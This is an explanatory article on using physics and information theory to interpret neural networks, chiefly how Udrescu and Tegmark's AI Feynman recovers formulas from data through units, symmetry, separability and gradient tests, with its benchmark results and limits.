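# Physics and information theory as tools for understanding neural networks: AI Feynman and its limits

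## What would it mean to understand a neural network as a physicist understands nature?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour comes from fitting it to examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. Networks recognise faces, translate languages and, as large language models, write prose and code. Engineers can list every operation a network performs, but, as Ganguli (2026) writes in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, "we hardly understand how it works".

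In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield built a neural network model of memory based on an analogy with magnets. His work contributed to modern deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Much of the research since then studies how a network's billions of interacting parts behave together, as physicists do with a gas or a magnet. Another line of research, led largely by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, draws instead on physicists' search for short, exact laws. Researchers train a network on data and then try to replace it with something a person can read. AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark introduced in 2019, does this for formulas. It performs symbolic regression, which means searching for a formula that fits a table of numbers without knowing the formula's form in advance.

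### What the numbers in a network do

The simplest common design, the feedforward network, alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a table of numbers (a matrix) and adds some constants, then applies a simple nonlinear operation to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. In symbols,

$$f(x)=\sigma_n A_n\cdots\sigma_2 A_2\,\sigma_1 A_1 x,$$

where each $A$ stands for a multiplication with its added constants and each $\sigma$ for a nonlinear operation. Without the nonlinear operations the whole stack would collapse into a single matrix. The matrix entries and constants are the network's parameters. They start out random. Training compares the network's output with the desired answer on many examples and shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, over and over.

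A trained network's parameters specify it completely, but they don't explain its behavior. In the recorded talk *AI for physics & physics for AI*, Tegmark (2020) gave the example of a network trained to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network learned to play well, opening a hole in the wall and sending the ball up through it. Tegmark had all 867,488 parameters and called them "completely useless as an explanation". They are enough to compute the next move for a given screen, but no one can tell from reading them what the moves have in common or whether the network would still play well on a screen that no one has tried.

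### Function and mechanism

Explaining a neural network can mean describing the function it computes, which is the rule that links inputs to outputs. It can also mean describing the mechanism, the internal steps the network uses to compute that function.

A formula can describe a network's output without showing how the network computes it. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) compares networks that multiply $n$ numbers together. A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one number is left. This takes about $4n$ neurons, the units that each compute one number in a layer. A network with a single layer between input and output needs $2^n$. For 32 numbers, that means about 128 neurons in the deep network and about 4.3 billion in the shallow one. The formula $x_1x_2\cdots x_{32}$ describes the output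 of both.

AI Feynman studies the function a trained network computes. It feeds the network chosen inputs and examines the outputs, so a formula it recovers describes the data and the rule the network has fitted, but doesn't explain the network's internal steps. The function is a practical place to start. Lin and colleagues warn that the weights of a trained network may not reveal the law behind its data, even when that law is exact and simple, because the data are limited, matching the law exactly would require infinitely large weights, and training seldom finds the best possible fit.

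### Symmetry, separability and three quantities measured in bits

Looking for a simple rule requires a definition of "simple". Two of the definitions physicists use concern the shape of a function.

A function has a symmetry when some change to its inputs leaves its output the same. The distance between two towns on a straight road depends on their positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, but moving the zero milestone back ten kilometres adds ten to both positions without changing the distance. A researcher who notices this can replace the two variables with their difference, $x_1-x_2$. A function is separable when it splits into a sum or product of parts with no variables in common. Kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, is the product of a part that depends only on mass and a part that depends only on speed, so a researcher can work out each part while holding the other fixed.

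The remaining definitions come from information theory. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the value of a random variable. If the variable takes the value $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a long record of its flips is mostly heads and compresses well.

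Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the example of a noisy disk drive that flips each stored bit with some fixed probability. Suppose this error rate is 10% and the original bits are 0 or 1 equally often. Before looking at the copy of a bit, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the original. Afterward, the reader still does not know whether the bit was flipped, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The copy therefore carries $1-0.47$, or about 0.53 bits of information about the original, even though 90% of the copied bits are correct. At an error rate of 50%, it carries none. Lin and Tegmark (2016) point out in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that mutual information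 also works for things that are not numbers, such as punctuation marks, whereas a correlation coefficient requires values that can be multiplied and averaged.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a formula, a number or an error. Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning*, chose rough conventions that a computer can evaluate quickly. A whole number $m$ takes $\log_2(1+|m|)$ bits and a fraction $m/n$ takes $\log_2[(1+|m|)\,n]$. A general decimal $r$ takes about $\log_2(|r|/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that counts. With $\varepsilon=2^{-32}$, the setting in most of their experiments, a fitted value of 1.4999917 takes almost 33 bits, while $3/2$ takes 3. The formula's prediction errors on the data also have a description length, so rounding to $3/2$ shortens the total description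 if it saves more bits on the formula than it adds to the errors.

### Intelligible intelligence

Tegmark calls the aim of this work "intelligible intelligence". A grant under that title ran from 2018 to 2020. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence* page describes the project's core as an algorithm that would turn networks into the simplest possible ordinary code, which people could read or verification software could check. Tegmark distinguishes this from explainability, by which he means that a system can, for example, give a patient some explanation in human terms of why it diagnosed cancer. He wants people to understand a system well enough to have grounds for trusting it.

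The programme rests on Tegmark's view that deep learning gets its strength from differentiability and that its inscrutability contributes nothing. For any setting of the parameters, one can calculate how a small change in each would alter the error, which makes it possible to search an exponentially large space of possibilities during training. If he is right, a network is a good tool for finding a function, but is no longer needed once the function is found.

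Wu and Tegmark tried this with a program called the AI Physicist. They gave it the successive positions of a ball moving in two dimensions and had it predict each position from the previous two. The ball's world had up to four regions with different laws, such as gravity, a spring-like force or an electromagnetic field. They did not give the program the laws or the boundaries. It trained several small networks together, using a scoring rule that gave most weight to whichever network already predicted a given point best, so each came to specialise in one region. A second set of functions learned where each network applied. The program then simplified the networks into formulas, rounded their constants wherever this shortened the total description, and stored the results for use in later worlds.

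In one region a fitted network reduced to a matrix with entries such as 1.99999990 and −0.99999994. Rounding turned it into

$$x_{t+2}=2x_{t+1}-x_t+0.010882,$$

with a matching equation for the vertical coordinate. This says that the velocity changes by the same amount at every step, which is motion in a uniform gravitational field. The description length of the law fell from 212.7 bits to 55.6, and that of the prediction errors fell slightly as well, from 2,524.1 to 2,519.6. By Wu and Tegmark's own formulas, the whole numbers in the rounded law account for only about 5 of the 55.6 bits. The rest goes on two decimals, which give the strength and direction of the field.

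The AI Physicist solved 92.5% of 40 such worlds, where solving a world meant getting every whole number and fraction in the law exactly right and every other constant accurate to one part in ten thousand. An ordinary network of similar size solved none, and its typical squared error was about a billion times larger. (The comparison leaves out points near walls and boundaries.) A version without the store of earlier results solved 90%, so the store's main benefit was speed. Wu and Tegmark acknowledge that these problems were easy. If someone had labelled the regions in advance, a standard network could have done the forecasting, and every law inside the regions was linear in the ball's positions. On a charged double pendulum, whose motion is nonlinear and chaotic, the program still sorted points into the right region with a median accuracy of 91%, but it recovered no law exactly and predicted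 no better than the ordinary network.

By 2021 the programme had split into separate tasks. In slides for a colloquium at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, Tegmark (2021) drew an arrow from data to a neural network and another from the network to a "model we can understand". He then listed what one might extract automatically: equations, conserved quantities and useful degrees of freedom. Conserved quantities are functions of a system's state, such as energy, that stay constant as the system moves. Useful degrees of freedom are the few variables in which a law takes a simple form.

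### Why a small network can be enough

All of this assumes there is something simple to extract. Lin and colleagues give a reason to think so. They began by asking how networks with only a few million parameters can classify photographs well when there are so many possible photographs. A greyscale photograph of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms. An arbitrary rule giving the probability that each one shows a cat would need a separate number for each, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe (about $10^{78}$).

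Bayes' theorem expresses the probability of a cat given these pixels in terms of the probability of these pixels given a cat. The negative logarithm of the second probability plays the role of a Hamiltonian, the function in physics that gives the energy of a system from the state of its parts, so improbable pictures have high energies. One standard network layer can convert the Hamiltonians of the various categories back into the probability of "cat". A network that can compute the Hamiltonians with little computation can therefore classify pictures with little computation too. Networks can compute polynomials this way: four neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, and addition takes almost no computation.

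Lin and colleagues then turn to physics to argue that the Hamiltonians of interest are simple polynomials. Hamiltonians in physics usually have low order, with no more than two to four variables multiplied together in any term. They are also local, meaning that things directly affect only their neighbours, and symmetric, meaning that the laws do not change from place to place or from moment to moment. An arbitrary Hamiltonian for 1,000 successive air pressure readings from a microphone has infinitely many parameters. Restricting it to second order leaves 501,501, allowing only neighbouring readings to interact leaves 2,000, and requiring the same law at every moment leaves 3.

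A similar argument explains why depth helps. Nature tends to produce complicated things in stages. For example, a few cosmological parameters determine the pattern of density in the early universe, which shapes the microwave background, which a satellite records as about $10^{12}$ numbers. Each stage has a short description. A deep network can undo the stages one at a time, and the multiplication example shows how much larger a network can need to be to do the same work in one layer.

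The argument establishes that a small network for such data exists, but Lin and colleagues set aside the question of whether training will find it. They also concede that a simple law can look very complicated to an observer who sees only some of the variables, or sees them scrambled.

### Data that do not come from physics

Drawings, text and music have no known Hamiltonian. Lin and colleagues expect the Hamiltonians of such data to be more complex than those of simple physical systems, but assume that human creations resemble the natural data that inspired them far more than they resemble random functions. They offer no measurements to support this assumption. Even if it is true, it does not justify the smaller parameter count, because a text can be far from random without its interactions being limited to neighbours, and that limit is what reduced the count from 501,501 parameters to 2,000.

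Text does seem to lack locality. Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between two symbols as the distance between them grew. If each symbol depended only on the one before, the information would fall exponentially. In English and French text, a Bach partita and a human chromosome, it fell roughly as a power of the distance, which is much slower. A model with a longer memory does not help, since even with an alphabet of four symbols, a memory of 1,000 symbols would require about $10^{602}$ parameters. A grammar that builds a sequence by repeatedly expanding symbols into further symbols can produce the slower decline. For language, then, the part of the argument about stages looks sounder than the part about locality.

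*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the curve for Wikipedia but doubted that the method showed a power law in ordinary prose. Lin and Tegmark had already noted that web markup seemed to dominate the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample. More recent evidence also supports a power law, though for a different quantity. *L²M* (2025) used language models to estimate the information that adjacent blocks of text share, and found that it grows as a power of the block length.

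Tables of mixed records, such as a spreadsheet of customers, are harder for networks because neighbouring columns may be unrelated and values can jump. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, cite studies in which networks do worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, and take this as evidence that success with images depends on the structure of images. This supports the general idea behind Lin and colleagues' argument but limits where it applies. Batterman and Woodward also caution that the statistical patterns that let a network succeed on new data may be too complex to match any category people recognise. They regard this as an empirical question, and it bears directly on Tegmark's programme.

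## How does AI Feynman turn data into a formula?

AI Feynman starts from a table in which each row lists the values of variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the value $y$ that an unknown function gives for them. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) compare the search for that function's formula to Johannes Kepler's work on tables of Mars's positions. Kepler worked for four years and made about 40 failed attempts before finding that Mars's orbit is an ellipse.

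### Why a computer can't just try every formula

A computer can write formulas as strings of symbols and test them against the data, shortest first. AI Feynman writes its strings in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operation after the things it acts on, so that $x+y$ becomes `xy+`. This makes parentheses unnecessary and keeps the strings short.

Testing every string soon takes too long, because an alphabet of $s$ symbols gives $s^n$ strings of length $n$. The formula for the momentum of a fast-moving particle, $mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, takes 14 symbols when written as `mv*1vv*cc*/-R/`, where `R` means square root. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives $20^{14}$ strings of that length, about $1.6\times10^{18}$, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 52,000 years to test them all. AI Feynman skips the many strings that are not valid formulas, but the number of valid ones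 still grows exponentially with length. Using a smaller alphabet doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the formulas longer. Without a symbol for $\pi$, for instance, the program has to write it as twice the arcsine of 1.

Udrescu and Tegmark thought it likely that symbolic regression is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proved it. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a given set of whole-number weights, each usable any number of times, can add up exactly to a target. This is a symbolic regression problem with one row of data, in which the weights are the inputs, the target is the output and addition is the only operation allowed. A fast method that always found the best formula would therefore solve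 the puzzle too. But the proof concerns the worst case, and a program can still be fast on the formulas that turn up in physics.

Before AI Feynman, the most successful approach was evolutionary. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes a program that starts with random formulas, recombines them, randomly alters parts, and keeps those formulas that fit the data best. On a 32-core computer, it took a few minutes to find a law for a mass on springs and about 30 hours for a double pendulum. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the complexity of the law. An improved version became the commercial program Eureqa, which Udrescu and Tegmark used as their main comparison for AI Feynman.

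AI Feynman shrinks the problem before searching for a formula. It relies on six properties that formulas in physics often have: the variables have units; the formula or part of it is a polynomial of low degree; it combines a few elementary functions; it is smooth; it has symmetries; and it is separable. Each part of the program exploits one or more of these properties. Whenever a step produces a simpler table of data, the program starts over on that table.

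### Units, polynomials and brute force

The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units. AI Feynman records the units of each variable as five whole numbers, the powers of the metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt. A velocity is $(1,-1,0,0,0)$ and a force is $(1,-2,1,0,0)$. The lists for the input variables form the columns of a matrix $M$, and the list for the output is the vector $b$. A solution of $Mp=b$ gives the powers to which the inputs can be raised so that their product has the same units as the output. Solutions of $Mu=0$ give combinations of inputs in which the units cancel. The program divides the output by the product and replaces the inputs with the unit-free combinations. It chooses solutions with as many zero powers as possible, so that each new variable involves few of the old ones.

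For the momentum formula, the units cancel only in the ratio $a=v/c$ and its powers. Dividing the momentum by $mv$ leaves $1/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, which takes seven symbols to write instead of 14. AI Feynman found the formula in 13 seconds. Sometimes this division leaves no variables. The energy of a raised weight, $U=mgz$, has the same units as the product $mgz$, so after dividing by that product, the program only has to find the constant 1.

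Units can also help during the search. The method in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) builds each formula symbol by symbol in reverse Polish notation and blocks any step that would, for example, add a velocity to a time. AI Feynman instead uses the units once, at the start, to reduce the number of variables.

It then tries to fit a polynomial, increasing the degree from 0 to 4. This is quick because finding the best coefficients only requires solving a system of linear equations. If no polynomial fits to within a typical error of $10^{-4}$, the program starts a brute-force search, trying strings in order of length with three different sets of symbols. It uses the data to calculate any constant that multiplies the whole formula or is added to it, so the string does not have to include that constant.

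A long enough search will turn up wrong formulas that happen to fit. To guard against this, AI Feynman uses a description length like the one in Wu and Tegmark's AI Physicist. Among the strings that fit closely enough, it chooses the one with the smallest value of

$$\log_2 N+\lambda\log_2\!\left[\max\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{10^{-15}}\right)\right],$$

where $N$ is the string's place in the order of trial and $\epsilon$ is its typical error. The first term roughly measures the description length of the formula, and the second stands for that of its errors. Udrescu and Tegmark set $\lambda$ to the square root of the number of rows. With 100,000 rows, halving the error is therefore worth about 316 extra bits of formula, while with 10 rows it is worth only about 3.

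The program also repeats both searches after applying a simple function to the output, such as squaring it, inverting it or taking its logarithm. For example, the distance between two points in space is the square root of a sum of squares. Squaring the output leaves a polynomial, which the polynomial fit finds immediately.

### What the neural network is for

AI Feynman now needs a neural network for the first time, because testing a function for symmetry or separability requires values that the table doesn't contain.

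To test whether a function depends only on the difference between two variables, the program has to add the same amount to both, hold every other variable fixed and check whether the output changes. If one row of the data table has $x_1=2.137$ and $x_2=3.755$, adding 1 to both means the program needs the function's value at $x_1=3.137$ and $x_2=4.755$. A table of randomly chosen points will almost never include that value, and the program cannot take new measurements.

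AI Feynman trains a neural network to predict $y$ from the inputs, then uses its prediction wherever it needs a value. The network is a plain feedforward one with six hidden layers, three of 128 neurons and three of 64. AI Feynman trains it on 80% of the rows and uses the other 20% to measure the validation error, which is the error on points outside the training data. Across Udrescu and Tegmark's test equations, this error ranged from about a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth of the typical size of the output.

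The network's estimates are never exact, so even a perfectly symmetric function will seem to change slightly when the program shifts its inputs. Every test therefore needs a tolerance, which depends on how well the network has learned the function, as measured by its validation error.

### Testing for symmetry

For each pair of variables, the program compares the network's output before and after adding the same constant to both. If

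$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=f(x_1+a,\,x_2+a,\,x_3,\dots)$$

to within seven times the validation error, it replaces the two variables with their difference. It also tests whether a sum, product or ratio could replace the pair. A ratio will do, for example, if multiplying both variables by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Each success removes one variable. Udrescu and Tegmark arrived at the factor of seven by experiment, choosing a value that worked well on their 100 main test equations.

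These tests can only find symmetries that involve two columns of the table, so they depend on the coordinates in which somebody recorded the data. Two of the test equations illustrate this. One is the distance between two points on a plane in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The other,

$$\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2-2x_1x_2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)},$$

is the same distance when each point is given by its distance from the origin and an angle. AI Feynman solved the first in 544 seconds from 100 rows, without the network. The version with angles took 2,135 seconds, 1,000 rows and a symmetry test, and the program failed on it altogether without dimensional analysis. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies the program to the Moon's motion, still counts the choice of coordinates among the things an expert has to settle beforehand.

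### Testing for separability

Suppose a function of two variables $u$ and $w$ is a product, $f(u,w)=g(u)\,h(w)$. Then for any constants $u_0$ and $w_0$,

$$f(u,w)=\frac{f(u,w_0)\,f(u_0,w)}{f(u_0,w_0)},$$

because the extra factors $g(u_0)$ and $h(w_0)$ cancel. AI Feynman sets $u_0$ and $w_0$ to the average values of the two variables and measures how far the equation is from holding:

$$\Delta_{\rm sep}(u,w)=\frac{1}{f_{\rm rms}}\left|f(u,w)-\frac{f(u,w_0)\,f(u_0,w)}{f(u_0,w_0)}\right|,$$

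where $f_{\rm rms}$ is the typical size of the output. If the typical value of $\Delta_{\rm sep}$ over the table is less than ten times the validation error, the program treats the function as a product.

Kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$, passes the test for products. With $m=2$, $v=3$ and both constants set to 1 for convenience, the left side is 9 and the right side is $1\times4.5/0.5$, which is also 9. The function $m+v$ fails, since the left side is 5 and the right side is $3\times4/2=6$, but it passes the corresponding test for sums, which uses addition and subtraction in place of multiplication and division. The program again relies on the network, since the table is unlikely to have a row with one variable exactly at its average and the others at the values needed.

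When there are more than two variables, the program tries every way of splitting them into two groups, which makes 7 splits for four variables and 255 for nine. Once it finds a split that works, it holds the second group fixed and sends the part of the formula that uses the first group back to the start as a new problem. If it solves that part, it divides the original output values by the result to get a data table for the second part. Because this table is made from the original values, it doesn't contain the network's errors.

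### Setting two variables equal

Some functions have no symmetry or separability of the kinds that these tests detect. The bell curve centred on zero,

$$f=\frac{e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}},$$

is an example, because $\sigma$ appears both in the exponent and in the denominator. For such cases the program uses the network to work out what happens when two variables are equal. With $\theta=\sigma$ the exponent is always $-\tfrac12$, so what remains is a constant divided by $\sigma$, a formula that brute force can find. Dividing the original function by this result removes the denominator and leaves $e^{1/2-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}$. The logarithm of that is $\tfrac12(1-\theta^2/\sigma^2)$, which brute force can also find. The whole calculation took about 50 minutes.

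### Newton's law of gravitation from start to finish

The force of gravity between two masses at points in space depends on nine variables, if $G$ counts as one alongside the two masses and six coordinates:

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{(\Delta x)^2+(\Delta y)^2+(\Delta z)^2},$$

where $\Delta x=x_2-x_1$, and likewise for $y$ and $z$. Written out in full in reverse Polish notation, the law takes 29 symbols. Even an alphabet of only 20 symbols would give more than $10^{37}$ strings of that length.

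AI Feynman begins with the units. The combination $Gm_1^2/x_1^2$ is a force, so the program divides $F$ by it. Nine variables built from three basic units (metres, seconds and kilograms) leave six unit-free combinations: $a=m_2/m_1$, $b=x_2/x_1$, and the remaining four coordinates divided by $x_1$, which become $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$. In these variables the law is

$$\frac{F}{Gm_1^2/x_1^2}=\frac{a}{(b-1)^2+(c-d)^2+(e-f)^2}.$$

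The program has only a table of values for this function. It trains a network on the table and finds that adding the same amount to $c$ and $d$ doesn't change the function's value, so it replaces them with $g=c-d$. Using the same test, it replaces $e$ and $f$ with $h=e-f$. The $x$ direction no longer has this symmetry because the program has used $x_1$ as its unit of length.

Four variables remain. The separability test shows that the function is a product of a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$, $g$ and $h$. The first part is proportional to $a$, which the polynomial fit finds. The second is not a polynomial, but its inverse is:

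$$(b-1)^2+g^2+h^2=b^2-2b+1+g^2+h^2.$$

The program multiplies the two parts together and puts the original variables back to get Newton's law. This took 5,975 seconds, or about an hour and 40 minutes.

AI Feynman can also find the formula without the units, but then it uses the network-based tests six times. Three symmetry tests let it replace each pair of coordinates with their difference. Two more let it combine $G$ and $m_1$ into a single variable, and then combine that variable with $m_2$. The sixth, a separability test, lets it split the masses and $G$ from the distance.

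### One hundred equations from the Feynman Lectures

To test the program, Udrescu and Tegmark built the Feynman Symbolic Regression Database from 100 equations in the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. They favoured the most complex equations but left out any with derivatives or integrals. The equations have between one and nine variables. Each comes with a table of units and 100,000 rows of data, with inputs mostly drawn at random between 1 and 5. A proposed formula passes only if a computer algebra program can simplify the difference between it and the true formula to zero.

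AI Feynman solved all 100 equations, with up to two hours of processor time for each. Eureqa solved 71 according to the equation-by-equation results, or 68 according to the paper's summary.

Udrescu and Tegmark attribute the biggest improvement to the neural network, which removes variables from the most complicated equations. But their equation-by-equation results show that the network plays a smaller role when units are available. Of the 100 equations, dimensional analysis alone solved 26, and only seven needed a network-based test. Eureqa failed on all seven, but it also failed on 22 others that AI Feynman solved with units, polynomials and brute force.

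The network matters much more when the program has no information about units. Without it, AI Feynman solved 93 equations, including 24 that Eureqa missed, and relied heavily on the tests for symmetry and separability. Eureqa solved two that AI Feynman missed under this condition. This may be a fairer comparison than the one with units, since Udrescu and Tegmark's description of Eureqa's setup mentions symbols, processors and rows of data but not units.

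They attribute the gap to how an evolutionary program searches. It keeps formulas that fit well, but a formula can fit well and still look nothing like the true one. If the true formula is a ratio, its numerator and denominator may each fit the data poorly alone, so the program discards them before it can combine them. Each time AI Feynman removes a variable, it almost certainly has a simpler version of the right problem, so it doesn't have to reach the answer through better and better approximations.

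Udrescu and Tegmark describe the 100 equations as a training set because they adjusted the program and its tolerances to do well on them. They then fixed all the settings and chose 20 harder equations from four graduate-level textbooks as a test. AI Feynman solved 18 of these (90%) and Eureqa solved 3 (15%). Seven of the 18 needed a network-based test, compared with seven of the first 100. The 90% is the better guide to how the program does on new equations of this kind, though 20 equations is a small sample.

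The data for all 120 equations are also tidier than laboratory data. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) points out that the database treats constants such as the speed of light as variables and draws their values from the range 1 to 5. Different laws can therefore become the same problem. Friction, $F=\mu N$, and the force on a charge, $F=qE$, are both the product of two numbers between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the problems have at least one such duplicate. The tables also contain only the variables in the formula, whereas someone studying friction might also record the contact area and the speed, and would have to discover that neither matters. Matsubara and colleagues made new versions with realistic values and irrelevant variables, and found that existing methods had a lot of room for improvement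 on them. The original database is still used, and Boussif and colleagues tested their method on it in 2026.

### The two failures

The two equations that AI Feynman failed to solve were too long for brute force, and the program had not managed to break either of them up.

One gives the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. Dimensional analysis reduced it to

$$-\frac{32\,a^2(1+a)}{5\,b^5}.$$

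This is a product of a part in $a$ and a part in $b$, so the separability test should have split it. But when $b$ varies by a factor of five, $b^5$ varies by a factor of 3,125, and the network could not fit a function with such a wide range accurately enough to pass the test. Finding the whole formula by brute force would have taken about two years. Udrescu and Tegmark suggest restricting the range of the inputs for the test, or working with the logarithm of the output. The same problem could well arise with real measurements, which often span many orders of magnitude.

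The other equation gives the electric force on a charge near a conducting sphere. In its reduced form,

$$a-\frac{1}{4\pi}\,\frac{a}{b(1-a^2)^2},$$

it does not separate, and brute force would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Much of the length comes from the choice of symbols. The factor $4\pi$ alone takes seven. With different electrical units, which absorb the $4\pi$, and a symbol for squaring, the formula shrinks to the ten-symbol string `aabaQ<Q*/-`, which brute force could find quickly. Udrescu and Tegmark take this as a sign that small changes would fix the problem. It also means that whether the program solves an equation can depend on conventions that have nothing to do with physics.

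*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that uses the network's gradients (how its output responds to small changes in the inputs) to find more general structure, and returns a Pareto frontier of candidate formulas.

### How much data and how little noise

Udrescu and Tegmark cut the data table for each of the 100 equations by a factor of ten at a time until the program failed. Ten rows were enough for most equations, but some needed 100 because with fewer rows the program returned a wrong formula that was simpler than the true one.

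The seven equations that relied on the network needed more data, between 100 and a million rows. The equation for gravitation needed the full million, ten times as many rows as the standard table has.

Noise made a similar difference. Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors to the output, starting at one part in a million of its typical size and increasing them tenfold each time. Most equations survived errors of 0.01%, and almost half survived 1%. Of the seven equations that used the network, two withstood errors of at most 0.1%, four withstood 0.01%, and gravitation withstood only 0.001%. These equations were more sensitive to noise partly because the network adds errors of its own, even when the data are perfect, and these complicate the later steps. Udrescu and Tegmark hoped for networks accurate to about one part in a million.

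They set the tolerances in these trials so that the program would return nothing rather than an only approximately correct formula. They did not tune the tolerances for each equation, so the program might handle more noise with better settings. They left tests with errors in the input variables, and tests on real measurements, for later work.

### Formulas without the structure of physics

Udrescu and Tegmark also ran both programs on formulas from *Genetic programming needs better benchmarks* (2012), a paper by McDermott and colleagues on test problems for evolutionary search. Most of these formulas combine elementary functions arbitrarily and don't describe anything in nature. AI Feynman solved 66.7% of them and Eureqa 48.9%.

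AI Feynman still outperformed Eureqa, but by less than on the harder physics equations, where it solved six times as many. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute its lower score to the formulas, which mostly lack the symmetries and separable parts that the network-based tests detect. When those tests detect nothing, the program cannot divide the problem and must rely on polynomials, simple transformations and brute force. The time brute force needs grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

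## What did AI Feynman 2.0 change, and did it help?

The first version of AI Feynman could replace two variables only with their sum, difference, product or ratio. It also relied on fixed tolerances, so a little noise or a slightly inaccurate network could make it miss a formula. The second version still trains a network, uses it to break the function into parts, and solves each part by polynomial fitting or brute force. Udrescu and colleagues changed how the program finds the parts and how it decides which formulas to keep.

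### Finding structure from gradients

The gradient of a function is the list of its rates of change, one for each input. A data table doesn't contain gradients, but a computer can use calculus to find the gradient of a trained network at any point.

Suppose a function of $x$, $y$ and $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$ only through some combination $h(x,y)$, so that $f(x,y,z)=g[h(x,y),z]$. Udrescu and colleagues call this a generalised symmetry, because any change to $x$ and $y$ that leaves $h$ the same also leaves $f$ the same. By the chain rule,

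$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=g_1\frac{\partial h}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}=g_1\frac{\partial h}{\partial y},$$

where $g_1$ is the rate at which $g$ changes with $h$. The value of $z$ affects only $g_1$, which multiplies both components. Changing $z$ can therefore stretch, shrink or reverse the gradient in $x$ and $y$, but it cannot turn it onto a different line. For most functions without this structure, it would.

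Take $f=e^{(x^2+y^2)z}$. Its gradient in $x$ and $y$ is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\right)=2zf\,(x,y),$$

which lies along the line through $(x,y)$ whatever the value of $z$. The gradient in $x$ and $z$ is $f\,(2xz,\;x^2+y^2)$. At $x=z=1$ this points along $(2,1)$ when $y=0$ and along $(2,5)$ when $y=2$. So $x$ and $y$ enter through a single combination, while $x$ and $z$ do not. The symmetry tests in the first version would miss the combination $x^2+y^2$.

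The program can run this test without a formula for $h$. It starts the slow search for one only after the test suggests that one exists.

To test a group of variables, the program takes a row of the data and holds the group's values fixed while it borrows values for the other variables from $m$ other rows. Each time, it records the direction of the gradient within the group as a vector $\hat v_j$ of length 1. It then computes

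$$V=1-\max_{|\hat\mu|=1}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat\mu\cdot\hat v_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the direction that best matches all of them. This makes $V$ one minus the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\frac1m\sum_j\hat v_j\hat v_j^{\,t}$. (The paper's text has "smallest", which contradicts its own formula.) If all the gradients lie along one line, $V$ is 0. In the example above, the two directions for $x$ and $z$ give a $V$ of about 0.13, and any set of directions for $x$ and $y$ gives 0. The program calculates $V$ at many points for every group of up to three variables, and picks the group with the smallest median.

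### When every variable enters through one combination

Sometimes all the variables enter through a single combination $h$, so that $f=g(h)$. Udrescu and colleagues call this compositionality. There are no other variables left to change, so the program searches for $h$ directly, trying short formulas until it finds one whose gradient is parallel to the network's gradient at the data points. It then replaces all the variables with $h$, which leaves a problem in one variable.

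Matching gradients works because, if the gradients of $f$ and $h$ are parallel, $f$ cannot change along a contour of $h$ (a set of points where $h$ has the same value). If each contour is also in one piece, $f$ depends only on $h$. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) uses the same idea to find a formula for what a single neuron computes. In one experiment, a network could sort points into two classes using $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$ or both. A formula search on the data alone returned $x_1x_2$, but matching the network's gradients gave $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, which tracked the network's output far more closely. Two rules can fit the same data equally well, so a formula for the data may not describe the network. Wetzel's tests were small, with two to six inputs, and in one the search replaced a division with a subtraction.

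The remaining gradient test looks for functions of the form $f=F[g(x_1)+h(x_2)]$, a property called generalised additivity. Einstein's rule for adding two velocities is an example. With speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light, it is

$$w=\frac{u+v}{1+uv},$$

which is neither a sum nor a product of a part in $u$ and a part in $v$. But the ratio of its two rates of change is $(1-v^2)/(1-u^2)$, which is such a product. In general the ratio equals $g'(x_1)/h'(x_2)$, so the program tests whether the ratio is separable. If it is, the program looks for formulas for the two parts and integrates them to get $g$ and $h$.

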